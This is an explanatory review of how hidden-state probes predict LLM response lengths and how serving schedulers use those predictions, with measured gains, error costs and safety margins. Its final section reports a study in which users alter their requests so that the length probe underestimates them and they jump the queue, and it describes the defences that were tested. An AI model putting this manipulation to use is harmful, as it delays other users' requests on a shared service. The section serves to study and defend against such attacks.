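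To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models "myopically". A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but errors on later tokens don't affect how it learns to compute those states. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary models did well and myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. On natural text, the difference was small. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of using them. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

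Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A model applies the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the model may also compute it at others where it isn't. This could easily apply to length. An estimate of the remaining length might help near the end of a response, when the model must either stop or continue. The same weights could then produce an estimate at the end of the prompt, where a probe would find it even though the model didn't use it there.

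Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny models on 64-token excerpts from children's stories. Myopic training did much more harm in this setup, with a loss of 3.29 compared with 2.53, so the importance of pre-caching depends heavily on the setup. Most of the features they examined were grammatical, and pre-caching contributed little to them. But partway through training, it began to contribute to a feature for how far into the original story a token came, which the model had to infer because the excerpts started at random points. This is the closest feature to length that they measured, although it concerns how much of the story has passed rather than how much is left.

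Their results for a larger model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, suggest the opposite. Features that mainly affected later tokens were less useful for predicting the next few tokens than features that mainly affected the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but they looked no more than five tokens ahead, and a response can be hundreds of tokens long.

Neither study trained a probe to predict response length. One could compare length probes on two versions of the same chat model, one with myopic training and one with ordinary training. If the probes were equally accurate, pre-caching wouldn't be needed to explain their success. If the myopic model's probe were much less accurate, that would suggest that ordinary training rewards the model for computing length information before it needs it.

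## How does a serving system use predicted lengths, and what does it gain?

A serving system uses predicted lengths mainly to decide which requests to run first. This use doesn't depend on whether the model plans its length. In published tests on busy servers, running requests with short responses first cut average latency by 2% to 50%, and those requests gained the most. Most of the gain came from having any reasonable ordering, and more accurate predictions added much less.

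### How requests share a GPU

After prefill, a server decodes each response, generating one token per step. A GPU can generate the next token of many responses in the same step, so servers run requests in batches. Older systems kept a batch together until its longest response ended. With continuous batching, each request leaves as soon as it finishes, and a waiting one can take its place at the next step. *Arrow* (2025) describes this method as widely adopted and mentions vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two common serving programs that use it.

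GPU memory limits how many requests can run together, because each one needs its own KV cache. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, give the size of this cache per token as

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for keys and values. For Llama-3.1-8B this is 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 128 KiB. A request with 10,000 tokens therefore takes 1.22 GiB, and the same request on Qwen3-32B takes 2.44 GiB. On an 80 GB GPU, Llama's weights occupy about 16 GB. The rest has room for nearly 1,000 requests of 500 tokens, but for fewer than 50 requests of 10,000 tokens.

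When the batch is full, new requests wait. Most systems take them first come, first served, so a request for a single word can wait behind several requests for essays, which is called head-of-line blocking. If the server has spare capacity, there is no queue to reorder, so predicted lengths can't shorten the wait.

### Running the shortest request first

Suppose three requests arrive together and are queued in an order that gives response lengths of 500, 20 and 50 tokens. The server handles one request at a time and generates one token per step.

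| Order | 500-token request finishes | 20-token request finishes | 50-token request finishes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 500 | 520 | 570 | 530 |
| Shortest first | 570 | 20 | 70 | 220 |

Shortest-job-first reduces the mean completion time from 530 steps to 220, but the long request finishes 70 steps later. The server does the same work and finishes at step 570 in either order.

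No other order has a lower mean. If a request of *a* tokens runs just before a shorter one of *b* tokens, swapping them makes the shorter one finish *a* steps earlier and the longer one *b* steps later. The total falls by *a* − *b*, so each such swap lowers it until the requests run from shortest to longest. Prediction errors therefore matter more when they reverse requests of very different lengths. Running the 50-token request before the 20-token one adds 30 steps to the total, while running the 500-token request before the 20-token one adds at least 480.

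### Interrupting a running request

Shortest-job-first can't help a short request that arrives just after a long one has started. Suppose the 500-token request starts alone and the other two arrive at step 100. Without interruption, the two short requests finish at steps 520 and 570, and the mean time from arrival to completion across all three is 463 steps. Shortest-remaining-time scheduling pauses the long request with 400 tokens left and finishes the short ones at steps 120 and 170. The mean falls to 220 steps.

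This policy needs an estimate of each response's remaining length. A scheduler can subtract the number of tokens generated so far from the first estimate, as Yan and colleagues' system does, or use predictions made during generation.

A paused request's KV cache stays in GPU memory unless the server removes it. The server can leave it there, using memory that other requests could use. It can also discard the cache and recompute it later, which repeats work, or copy it to CPU memory and back, which takes time. Each option takes more memory or time as the response grows. In the example, the request is paused after only 100 tokens, which take up 12.5 MiB on Llama-3.1-8B. After 10,000 tokens, the cache would be 100 times as large.

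### TRAIL's limit on interruptions

Shahout and colleagues designed their system, TRAIL, to interrupt requests only while their caches are small. TRAIL can pause a request only during its first C × r steps, rounded down, where r is the first estimate of the response's length and C is a constant. After that, the request runs until it ends. With C = 0.8 and a first estimate of 76.8 tokens, the middle of the probe's second length range, TRAIL can pause the request during the first 61 steps. If the response turns out to have 400 tokens, TRAIL generates the other 339 without interruption, even if later estimates are much higher than the first.

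Shahout and colleagues tried several values of C at a request rate of 14. Latency was lowest at C = 0.8, slightly higher at 0.5, and worse at both 0.2 and 1. Some interruption therefore helped, but unlimited interruption added too much overhead. The best value will depend on the GPU's memory and the length of the responses.

They also derived a formula for the mean completion time on a simplified server that runs one request at a time, with requests arriving at random. For a request with true length x and first estimate r, it has the form

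waiting time + ∫₀^(Cr) da / (1 − ρ(r − a)) + (x − Cr).

Here a is the number of steps the request has already received, and ρ(y) is the share of the server's time that goes to requests with predicted lengths up to y. The integral covers the steps in which shorter requests can interrupt this one, and the last term covers the protected steps. Suppose that x and r are both 100 and that ρ stays at one half. Each unprotected step then takes two steps of real time on average. From start to finish, the request takes an average of 200 steps of real time with C = 1, 180 with C = 0.8 and 150 with C = 0.5. But a lower C increases the waiting time, because a short request is more likely to arrive when a long one can no longer be paused.

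The formula shows this trade-off, but it can't justify the limit on interruptions. Shahout and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified server has no memory constraint. With perfect predictions, unlimited interruption would give such a server the lowest mean. The case for C = 0.8 therefore comes from the experiments and a simulation in which the limit reduced memory use. The printed formula also overstates the time for requests that end before step Cr, because the integral continues past the end of the response.

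### TRAIL's measured gains

Shahout and colleagues tested TRAIL with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one A100 GPU, using 10,000 Alpaca prompts. Its mean latency was 1.66 to 2.01 times lower, depending on the load, than that of vLLM 0.5.0 serving requests in order of arrival. Its mean time to the first token was 1.76 to 24.07 times lower.

These gains come from both a new scheduling policy and a new predictor. Shahout and colleagues also ran TRAIL with BERT's length estimates instead of the refined hidden-state estimates. This version was slower than the full system but still faster than vLLM, so the policy accounts for part of the gain. Adding BERT's estimates to vLLM without TRAIL's policy barely helped, because vLLM gave new requests priority over running ones.

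In this first version, from 2024, BERT also ordered the new requests, and the system used hidden states only once the model had started writing. *Jumping the Line* and Wang and colleagues both describe the version published in 2025 as taking its first estimate from the served model's own states. Yan and colleagues, who used TRAIL as a baseline, list a separate predictor for arriving requests as well. The descriptions are compatible because a request has no hidden states until the server has processed its prompt, so a system that sorts requests before prefill needs another source for the estimate.

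### How much accuracy matters

Wen and colleagues tested OUTLETS, their predictor built on a draft model, in a system that runs prefill and decoding on separate machines. The system had one prefill instance and three decoding instances. They sent it 1,914 ShareGPT requests with short prompts, at 100 per second. At that rate, all the requests arrive within about 20 seconds, but the slowest took over 100 seconds to finish, so the test resembles a burst more than steady traffic.

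The baseline, vLLM 0.13.0, assigned requests to decoding instances in rotation and ran them in order of arrival. With OUTLETS, the system sent each request to the instance with the least predicted work and ran the shortest requests first. For responses under 800 tokens, the 99th-percentile latency, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, fell from 59.8 to 39.0 seconds (34.8%). For responses of at least 1,300 tokens, it fell slightly, from 103.0 to 100.1 seconds, so favoring short requests didn't slow down the long ones. Throughput rose by 3.3%, and average latency fell by only 2%, from 51.6 to 50.5 seconds.

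Wen and colleagues then kept this policy and changed only the predictor. The next table gives the means of five runs, with latencies in seconds. These runs used a slower mode of vLLM that keeps a response from changing with the other requests in its batch, so the latencies aren't comparable with those above. "Short", "medium" and "long" are 99th-percentile latencies for responses of under 800 tokens, 800 to 1,299 tokens, and 1,300 tokens or more.

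| Source of the estimate | MAE in tokens | Average latency | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 77.5 | 90.9 | 120.8 | 165.7 |
| Asking the model | 1,014.7 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 119.9 | 166.6 |
| BERT | 309.4 | 70.6 | 45.9 | 114.0 | 161.0 |
| OPT | 306.4 | 70.0 | 54.3 | 114.1 | 158.8 |
| MLP probe | 268.0 | 69.0 | 45.4 | 110.7 | 156.5 |
| OUTLETS | 221.9 | 68.7 | 45.3 | 104.1 | 154.6 |
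| True length | 0 | 67.7 | 45.5 | 97.3 | 150.3 |

For short requests, predicted lengths from BERT, the MLP probe and OUTLETS all worked about as well as the true lengths, evidently because the system only needs to tell short responses from long ones. Better predictions mattered more for medium requests, where OUTLETS saved about 10 seconds compared with BERT, and using the true lengths would have saved another 7.

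Average latency differed little among the trained predictors. Knowing the true lengths reduced average latency by 9.8 seconds. BERT achieved 71% of that reduction, the MLP probe 87% and OUTLETS 90%. The model's own estimates also reduced latency, although they were off by about 1,000 tokens for responses that averaged 1,127. They must have ordered the requests somewhat better than chance.

Yan and colleagues reached a similar result with LEAP, their linear probe. They ran Qwen3-8B on one A800 GPU, with ShareGPT requests arriving at 2.65 per second. They used the same scheduler with every predictor, so the row for TRAIL reflects its predictions without its limit on interruptions. Latency per token is a request's total time divided by the length of its response.

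| Predictor | Mean latency per token (ms) | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| None (order of arrival) | 251.0 | 1,094 |
| TRAIL | 107.4 | 945 |
| Zheng and colleagues' uncertainty-aware predictor | 78.5 | 1,090 |
| Qiu and colleagues' BERT model | 76.1 | 1,108 |
| Fu and colleagues' ranker | 75.6 | 1,121 |
| LEAP | 63.6 | 1,142 |

Replacing arrival order with Fu and colleagues' ranker saved 175 ms per token, and replacing the ranker with LEAP saved another 12 ms. LEAP's extra gain could come from better ordering or from running on the CPU, which leaves the GPU free for the model. Each row is a single run on a shared machine, so the differences of 1 to 3 ms between the separate text models mean little.

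Measuring latency per token also makes shortest-first scheduling look especially good. A 10-second wait adds 1,000 ms per token to a 10-token response but only 10 ms per token to a 1,000-token response. Moving the wait from the short response to the long one greatly lowers the mean, even though the total waiting time is the same. Yan and colleagues note that long requests waited longer than they would have if requests had been served in order of arrival.

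The time to the first token didn't improve in this test. It was 55 ms when requests were served in order of arrival and 55 to 67 ms with the predictors, whereas TRAIL had reduced it by a factor of up to 24. The predictors probably didn't help here because requests waited mostly after prefill, when reordering can't make the first token arrive much sooner. Yan and colleagues' server processed prompts in order of arrival and let up to 512 requests hold memory, but only 64 of them generated tokens at any step.

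### Completion time and padding with EGTP

*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* tested EGTP, its entropy-weighted predictor, with shortest-job-first scheduling on vLLM. On long documents, the average completion time (reported without units) was 4.20 with EGTP and 9.45 with TRAIL's predictor, the next best. On reasoning prompts, it was 8.21 with EGTP and 9.30 with the next-best predictor. The comparison doesn't include first-come, first-served scheduling, so it shows EGTP's advantage over other predictors but not the gain from using predictions at all.

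The test also measured padding, the extra space that a system allocates to short responses when it batches them with longer ones:

padding ratio = (allocated − needed) / needed.

If a system allocates 120 units for a response that needs 100, the ratio is 0.2. EGTP's ratio was 0.18 on long documents and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. The best competing method, a classifier based on Fu and colleagues' work, had ratios of 0.21 and 0.14.

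It is unclear how much this padding affected performance in practice. Padding to the longest response is a problem for systems that keep a batch together until the end, but vLLM uses continuous batching, so a finished response frees its place at once. Throughput with EGTP was 1% higher than with the next best predictor on long documents but 29% higher on reasoning prompts. The larger gain is hard to explain, because changing the order of requests doesn't change how many tokens the model has to write, and in Wen and colleagues' test even using the true lengths raised throughput by only about 2%. Another group would need to reproduce the 29% gain before anyone relies on it.

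### Choosing a machine

Predicted lengths can also help spread requests over several machines. Suppose one machine is running three requests with 100 tokens left each, and another is running a single request with 2,000 tokens left. A dispatcher that counts requests would send the next request to the second machine, while one that adds up the predicted remaining lengths would send it to the first.

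*Inference without Interference* (2024) proposed using predicted lengths to assign requests in systems with separate prefill and decoding machines. A small language model on the prefill machine predicts a length range for each request, and the dispatcher uses that range to choose a decoding machine. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of machine matters less than the order within each queue. When they assigned requests in rotation and used length only to sort the queues, the 99th-percentile latency for short requests was 38.0 seconds, slightly better than with load balancing. Load balancing increased throughput by 1.8%.

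An estimate made before decoding can't correct an imbalance that develops later. ARES, presented in *Adaptive rescheduling in prefill-decode disaggregated LLM inference* (2025) by Wang, Hong and colleagues (not the group behind ProD), addresses this. According to Wen and colleagues, it estimates the remaining generation time from hidden states and uses the estimate to balance load between machines. Moving a request after it has started also means moving its KV cache, so a move is worthwhile only if enough of the response is left to justify the transfer. Predictions made during generation are well suited to this decision. Wen and colleagues used only estimates made from the prompt in their own system and didn't test moving requests.

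### When memory runs out

A server may have to interrupt requests even if its scheduling policy doesn't call for it, because the caches of running requests keep growing and can fill GPU memory. This happens often with reasoning models. Shi, Huang and colleagues replayed 399 olympiad mathematics problems on Qwen3-32B, using eight H200 GPUs. The median response was 17,089 tokens long. On each of three systems, vLLM and two that save caches in CPU memory, 21% to 23% of requests stalled for more than a minute. In a separate test with less GPU memory, one request paused for 21.5 seconds, generated 28 tokens, then paused for another 26.3 seconds.

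The serving system Stint pauses the request with the longest predicted remaining length, so that requests that are nearly done can finish and free their memory. A small predictor estimates from the hidden states what fraction of the response is complete, and Stint converts this fraction into a length. Stint normally renews the estimate every 64 tokens and counts down in between. It saves the paused request's cache in CPU memory. Stalled requests get priority to return, and Stint does not pause them again until they have written 64 new tokens.

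Compared with vLLM, which discards and recomputes the caches, Stint raised throughput by 12.0% and halved the 99th-percentile time per token. No request paused for more than 50 seconds, whereas the worst pauses under the other systems lasted 11 to 14 minutes. However, 74% of the requests finished later than under vLLM, with a median slowdown of 5%, and the server needed about four times as much CPU memory. Stint brought no gain on workloads with short responses.

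When Shi, Huang and colleagues tested the components separately, the gain in throughput came from saving more caches and bringing back stalled requests. Choosing which request to pause by predicted length shortened pauses but lowered throughput. A request with many tokens left to generate may hold only a small cache, so pausing it frees little memory and the server may soon have to pause another.

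### What the predictions cost

Predicting the length takes little computation. TRAIL's probe adds only about 0.03% to the model's own. In large batches, one prediction takes about half a microsecond on a GPU and 6 to 9 microseconds on a CPU. OUTLETS takes longer, at 0.7 ms per step for the length prediction, plus 1.7 ms for the draft network if the system isn't already running one.

Prediction also takes time beyond the arithmetic, because the server has to copy the hidden states, run the probe at the right moment and pass the result to the scheduler. Yan and colleagues compared renewing the estimates during decoding with counting down from the first estimate, and found that the delay outweighed the benefit of better estimates. On ShareGPT, renewing the estimates reduced the error of TRAIL's predictor from 245 to 167 tokens but increased the mean response time by 13%. For LEAP, the error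 fell from 155 to 142 tokens and the response time rose by 9%. The results on LMSYS were similar.

These slowdowns are far larger than 0.03%, but they are partly due to the particular implementation tested. Yan and colleagues ran vLLM in eager mode, which launches each GPU operation separately and is generally slower than the usual optimised mode. Each comparison also used only 128 requests per dataset. Updating the estimate every 64 tokens, as Stint does, would avoid most of the prediction work.

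Estimating length once per request can add very little overhead. LEAP's probe has 4,097 parameters and uses one hidden state from layer 30 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. As in TRAIL, the CPU computes the estimate while the GPU runs the remaining layers. In all 144 trials, the estimate and the initial ordering were ready before prefill ended. One CPU core could make about 58,000 predictions per second, far more than a single GPU needs.

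### Use outside research

There is no clear public evidence that a commercial service uses predictions from hidden states to schedule requests. TRAIL, LEAP and Stint are research systems built on modified versions of vLLM. Wen and colleagues describe their serving system as production-grade, but their results come from replayed ShareGPT requests, not live traffic.

The closest example is the platform in *DeepServe* (2025), which serves language models at scale. It predicts length ranges with a small separate language model instead of hidden states. Its developers chose ranges because random sampling makes exact lengths hard to predict and approximate lengths are enough for scheduling.

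Support in the standard serving programs is also uncertain. *Clairvoyant* (2026), a paper on shortest-job-first scheduling, cites a 2025 proposal on vLLM's public issue tracker to add such a policy, with protection for requests that have waited too long. vLLM's developers may not have adopted it, and the policy would still need a source of length estimates. It is not known whether SGLang, another widely used serving program, has anything similar.

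LEAP's prototype runs on a single GPU, and Yan and colleagues leave open how it would work with models split across GPUs, prompts that the server processes in chunks, or cached prompt prefixes shared between requests. Each served model would also need its own trained probe.

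## When do length predictions fail, and what do the errors cost?

Length predictions are least reliable for long responses, and underestimating a long response is usually worse for a serving system than overestimating a short one. Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because studies often leave out responses that hit a length limit. Some schedulers now add a safety margin to each prediction or give lower priority to requests that might run long, and at least one uses no predictions.

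### Responses that hit the limit

Merzouk and colleagues dropped responses that reached 1,024 tokens. This removed almost none of Llama-3.1-8B's responses on GSM8K, but it removed nearly a third of the test responses and 37.5% of the training responses on OpenThoughts-1k. On MMLU-Pro, it removed 14% of the test responses but only 4.8% of the training responses, so response lengths evidently differed between the training and test questions.

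Suppose a model's five responses to a prompt would have 400, 700, 900, 1,300 and 2,000 tokens, with a mean of 1,060 and a median of 900. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only the first three finish, and these have a mean of 667 and a median of 700. A probe trained only on those three will predict too few tokens, and a test on finished responses won't reveal the problem. A prediction of 700 is off by 167 tokens on average for the three finished responses, but by 480 for the full lengths of all five.

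Merzouk and colleagues drop unfinished responses because labelling them as 1,024 tokens long would teach the probe to underestimate. But if the aim is to predict the length of all responses, dropping them biases the mean even more. Labelling the last two of the five responses with the limit gives a mean of 810, which is closer to the true mean of 1,060 than the 667 that results from dropping them. The median is still 900, because it doesn't depend on how far the longest responses run past the limit. A predictor trained on absolute error could therefore use these labels, as long as more than half of the responses to a prompt finish. If a server enforces the same limit, an unfinished response also really does use 1,024 tokens.

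Predictions made during generation can also be skewed by the length limit in the training data. No training response exceeds 1,024 tokens, so one that has reached 900 has at most 124 left, and the probe can learn to predict that any response this long will end soon. On a server with a higher limit, it could badly underestimate the length of the responses that take up the most time. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether a model's hidden states indicate that its response will exceed the limit.

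The 2,048-token limit that Wen and colleagues used may also have removed many responses. Their final Alpaca datasets keep at least 97% of the original 52,000 prompts, but their ShareGPT datasets keep about half of the original 58,674 conversations for Llama-3.1-8B and 22% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They don't say how much of this loss comes from the length limit. When they raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for their test on HumanEval programming problems, Qwen's responses averaged 2,325 tokens, so the 2,048-token limit would probably have removed more than half of them.

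Reasoning models can write much longer responses. The median response to the olympiad problems used to test Stint had 17,089 tokens. OUTLETS was off by 25% on GSM8K, and the same percentage error on a response of 17,089 tokens would be about 4,300 tokens, or roughly 1 GiB of KV cache on Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues call reliable length prediction for chain-of-thought reasoning an open problem. Sheng and colleagues found correlations above 0.8, which suggests that ranking such responses by length is feasible, but a predictor can rank responses well and still be off by thousands of tokens.

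### Why underestimates usually cost more

Suppose ten requests of 100 tokens and one of 1,000 are waiting, and the server handles one at a time, generating one token per step. If it runs the short requests first, the eleven requests finish after 682 steps on average. If the scheduler underestimates the long request and runs it first, all ten short ones wait an extra 1,000 steps, and the average rises to 1,500. If it instead overestimates one short request and runs it last, only that request waits much longer, and the average rises to 764.

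Whether overestimates or underestimates do more damage depends on the mix of requests. With ten long requests and one short one, overestimating the short request does ten times as much damage as underestimating a long one. In practice, underestimates are the bigger problem because most workloads contain many fairly short responses and a few very long ones.

For memory, underestimates are more disruptive than overestimates, and this asymmetry doesn't depend on the mix in the same way. A server that underestimates response lengths can admit too many requests. Their caches can then fill the GPU's memory, and the server has to interrupt some of the requests. An overestimate leaves some reserved memory unused, which can keep another request waiting but doesn't interrupt work in progress. Zhang and colleagues add that current serving programs reduce the effect by allocating the cache in small blocks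 as a response grows.

An underestimate is easy to detect because the response runs past its predicted length, but detecting it only helps if the scheduler can still interrupt the request. In TRAIL, an underestimated request starts too early, and it also becomes uninterruptible too soon because TRAIL bases its limit on interruptions on the first estimate. An overestimated request, by contrast, may sit in the queue without producing any output that could correct the estimate.

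The MAE doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, so predictors with the same MAE can perform differently. In Wen and colleagues' test with load balancing, BERT and OPT had nearly the same MAE, but the 99th-percentile latency for short requests was about 8 seconds higher with OPT. When the system assigned requests to machines in rotation, that latency was about 46 seconds with either predictor. OPT's errors apparently increased latency by causing the load balancer to choose worse machines.

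### Adding a safety margin

MAPS, Zhang and colleagues' system, uses conformal calibration to add a margin to each prediction based on recent underestimates. Its predictor is a small fine-tuned language model, but the calibration needs only predicted and true lengths, so it would also work with a probe.

1. For each of the last n finished requests, compute the underestimate s = max(0, true length − predicted length). An overestimate counts as zero.
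2. Sort these values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share α of requests that may still exceed their corrected prediction, and take the value at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the margin q.
4. Add q to the prediction for each new request.

Suppose α is 20% and the last nine underestimates were 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 tokens. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the margin is the eighth smallest value, 60, and a prediction of 200 tokens becomes 260. MAPS uses the last 500 requests and an α of 10%, so its margin is the 451st smallest value.

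If new requests resemble the recent ones, then on average at most a share α of responses will be longer than their corrected predictions. This holds for any distribution of response lengths. The next table shows how often the predictions were too low, and by how much in the worst case.

| Prediction | Share too low | Largest underestimate, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64% | 503 |
| Raised by 10% | 56% | 501 |
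| With the calibrated margin | 9% | 377 |

The uncorrected predictions were usually too low, even though Zhang and colleagues had trained the predictor on the longest of eight responses to each prompt. Raising every prediction by 10% barely helped, because this adds only 10 tokens to a prediction of 100 tokens, even when the response is 600 tokens long. The calibrated margin met its 10% target and reduced the worst underestimate by 126 tokens, which suggests that the margin was about that size.

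The guarantee applies to requests as a whole, not to each kind of request. A request for one word gets the same margin as a request for an essay, so the 9% of responses that still run over could be mostly long ones. The window also contains only finished requests, so if users suddenly start asking for longer texts, the new long responses will enter it last.

Adding the same margin to every prediction doesn't change their order either, so any benefit must come mainly from reserving memory and choosing machines. MAPS uses the prediction plus this margin to estimate how much cache a request will need, then picks the machine with the shortest queue among those with enough free memory. Without the margin, average latency was 18.4% higher and 99th-percentile latency 14.3% higher. Replacing the predictor with the less accurate one from Zheng, Ren and colleagues raised them by 10.1% and 9.2%. In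 this system, allowing for underestimates reduced latency more than using the more accurate predictor did.

Across all tests, MAPS had 42.6% lower average latency than vLLM, SGLang and Llumnix, the three systems Zhang and colleagues compared it with. However, they gave the two decoding machines different amounts of usable memory to imitate the imbalance that develops on a busy service, and this setup favours a scheduler that takes memory into account.

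### Giving less priority to risky requests

A scheduler can also predict the whole distribution of possible lengths and use it to judge the risk of a very long response. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* does this with a log-t distribution, which describes a length X as

X = e^(μ + σY).

Here Y follows Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. The median length is e^μ, σ controls the spread, and a third parameter, fixed at 3.5, sets how heavy the tails are. With a median of 200 tokens and σ = 0.5, one response in ten would exceed about 440 tokens and one in a hundred about 1,500. With a log-normal distribution, which uses an ordinary bell curve for Y, those lengths would be 380 and 640 tokens.

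The log-t distribution passed a standard test of fit for 90.6% of the study's 1,000 chat prompts, compared with 60.3% for the log-normal. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the study tested each curve on the same responses used to fit it. A DeBERTa model with 86 million parameters predicts μ and σ from the prompt's text, without using hidden states.

The scheduler, TIE (tail inflated expectation), runs the request with the lowest score first:

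score = mean length + β × mean length of the longest 10% of responses.

Both means treat any response that would exceed the server's token limit as ending at that limit. Without this cap, the mean of the log-t distribution would be infinite because its tail is so heavy. The weight β is 0.1 times the number of waiting requests divided by the largest batch size, but never below 0.1 or above 0.5. A long queue therefore makes the scheduler more cautious.

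Suppose request A always gets a response of 300 tokens, while request B gets 100 tokens nine times out of ten and 1,900 the other time. B has the lower mean, 280 tokens, so a scheduler that used only the mean would run it first. The longest tenth of B's responses averages 1,900 tokens. With β = 0.1, A's score is 300 + 30 = 330 and B's is 280 + 190 = 470, so A goes first. If the queue is three times the batch size, β is 0.3, and the scores are 390 for A and 850 for B.

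Each score also shrinks by 10% for every 30 seconds the request waits. After five minutes it is about a third of its original value, so even a very long request eventually runs.

With Llama-3-8B and 100 LMSYS requests per second, TIE's average latency was 0.67 seconds per token. Latency was 2.31 times as high with Fu and colleagues' ranker and 4.73 times as high when requests were served in order of arrival. In an offline test with 10,000 Alpaca prompts, TIE finished the first 3,000 responses 1.42 times as fast as the ranker. A scheduler can finish 3,000 responses sooner just by choosing shorter ones, so this speedup isn't a gain in tokens per second.

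TIE achieves most of the improvement without its penalty for risk. With the mean alone as the score, latency was 0.75 seconds per token, about half the ranker's. Adding the penalty reduced average latency by a further 11% and the 90th percentile by 21%. Some of the gain may also come from the implementation, because TIE makes its predictions in the background in batches, while earlier schedulers typically hold each request until they have a prediction for it.

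In an independent comparison by Yan and colleagues, TIE's predictor did no better than Fu and colleagues' ranker. The load and the served model were different from those in the original test, so this doesn't refute the large advantage TIE showed there, but it suggests that the advantage depends on the setup. Training TIE's predictor also requires repeated responses to each prompt (20 in the main tests), which a service can't get from its ordinary logs.

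### Scheduling without predicted lengths

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, argue that schedulers shouldn't depend on length predictions at all. They ran 18 combinations of model and prompt 20 times each, using Qwen-2-7B and a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama. On chat prompts, the standard deviation of the response lengths was 10% to 47% of the mean. On reasoning problems it was at most 19%, partly because some responses got stuck in loops until they hit the system's limit. If every response stops at that limit, the measured standard deviation is zero, even if the lengths would otherwise have varied.

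This is weak evidence against prediction. The sample is tiny, and with a spread of 10% to 47%, a scheduler can still distinguish a 50-token answer from a 2,000-token one. Their better argument concerns the slowest requests and would hold even with perfect length predictions. If short requests keep arriving, a scheduler that always prioritises them can postpone a long request repeatedly. This lowers average latency but can make the worst latency very high. Queueing theory predicts that this problem is most serious when extremely long jobs are rare, as they are when a server limits response length.

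Their scheduler, UniBoost, starts from the order of arrival and gives each request a head start that shrinks as the server works on it. It runs the requests with the lowest value of

arrival time − (1/γ) × ln(1 / (1 − e^(−γw))),

where w is the number of tokens processed so far, or the length of the prompt if that is larger. Suppose time is measured in steps and γ is 0.01. The head start is 235 steps for a new request with a 10-token prompt and less than one step for a request that has reached 500 tokens. The new request can therefore overtake the old one only if it arrived less than about 234 steps later. A larger γ makes the order closer to first come, first served. UniBoost adjusts γ to the latencies it has recently measured.

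UniBoost re-evaluates a request's priority only when its length passes 256 tokens, 512, 1,024 and so on, to avoid moving caches in and out of memory too often. This happens at most six times during a 10,000-token response.

Li and colleagues compared UniBoost with a version of TRAIL that knew the true lengths, on a mixture of 70% reasoning requests and 30% requests from Azure traces. UniBoost's 99th-percentile latency was 35.1% lower, but its average latency was 19.1% higher. Throughput was nearly the same. Better length predictions wouldn't have closed the gap for the slowest requests, since TRAIL already had the true lengths. TRAIL would still be the better choice for minimizing average latency on this mixture if its predictions were accurate enough.

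### Users who try to gain priority

Users can also cause prediction errors on purpose. When a scheduler favours short responses, users have a reason to make the predictor underestimate theirs. *Jumping the Line* showed that altered requests could mislead TRAIL's probe, reducing predicted lengths by up to 83.4% while most responses to open-ended requests stayed several hundred tokens long. The effect was large for all four models on Alpaca, but varied on UltraChat, where the median reduction for Qwen2.5-7B was close to zero.

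In the serving tests, altered requests finished up to 1.53 times as fast on average. Part of this speed-up came from shorter responses rather than higher priority. When only 16 requests could run at once, some other users' requests took noticeably longer. These tests were small, with five workloads of 25 requests each, one 8-billion-parameter model and one GPU. The attacker also had full access to the model and the probe, which users of a commercial service wouldn't normally have. Requests altered for one model still lowered another model's predictions, but by less than requests altered for that other model.

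Altering a request to gain priority often made the answer worse. On Alpaca, a judge preferred Llama-3-8B's normal answers to the dataset's reference answers 84% of the time, but its answers to altered requests only 23% of the time. The drop was smaller for the other three models, and most multiple-choice scores changed little. A user who needs a good answer would therefore often gain little by altering the request.

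*Jumping the Line* tested two simple defences. One raises any prediction below a set minimum to that minimum, and the other rounds predictions up to the next multiple of a fixed number of tokens. The table shows the results with 16 requests running at once. Each slowdown figure is the level that only 5% of ordinary requests exceeded. Each defence has its own baseline because the two were tested in separate runs.

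| Predictions used by the scheduler | Speed-up of altered requests | Slowdown of ordinary requests | Ordinary requests delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (first baseline) | 1.43× | 1.35× | 37% |
| Minimum of 80 tokens | 1.36× | 1.26× | 27% |
| Minimum of 120 tokens | 1.20× | 1.22× | 59% |
| Unchanged (second baseline) | 1.42× | 1.43× | 55% |
| Rounded up to multiples of 32 | 1.42× | 1.38× | 51% |
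| Rounded up to multiples of 64 | 1.35× | 1.21× | 40% |
| Rounded up to multiples of 128 | 1.25× | 1.13× | 44% |

Rounding to multiples of 128 looks like the better defence, because it nearly eliminated the large slowdowns without delaying more ordinary requests. However, the scheduler can then no longer distinguish a 130-token request from a 250-token one. This may do little harm, since Fu and colleagues found that grouping requests into 100-token ranges ordered them almost as well as their ranker did.

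Neither defence removed the advantage completely. The paper also suggests training the probe on altered requests and checking whether small changes to a request cause large changes in the probe's prediction, but tests neither idea. Another suggestion is to take waiting time into account, as TIE does. This would limit how long other users wait because of manipulated predictions, but it wouldn't make the predictions harder to manipulate.
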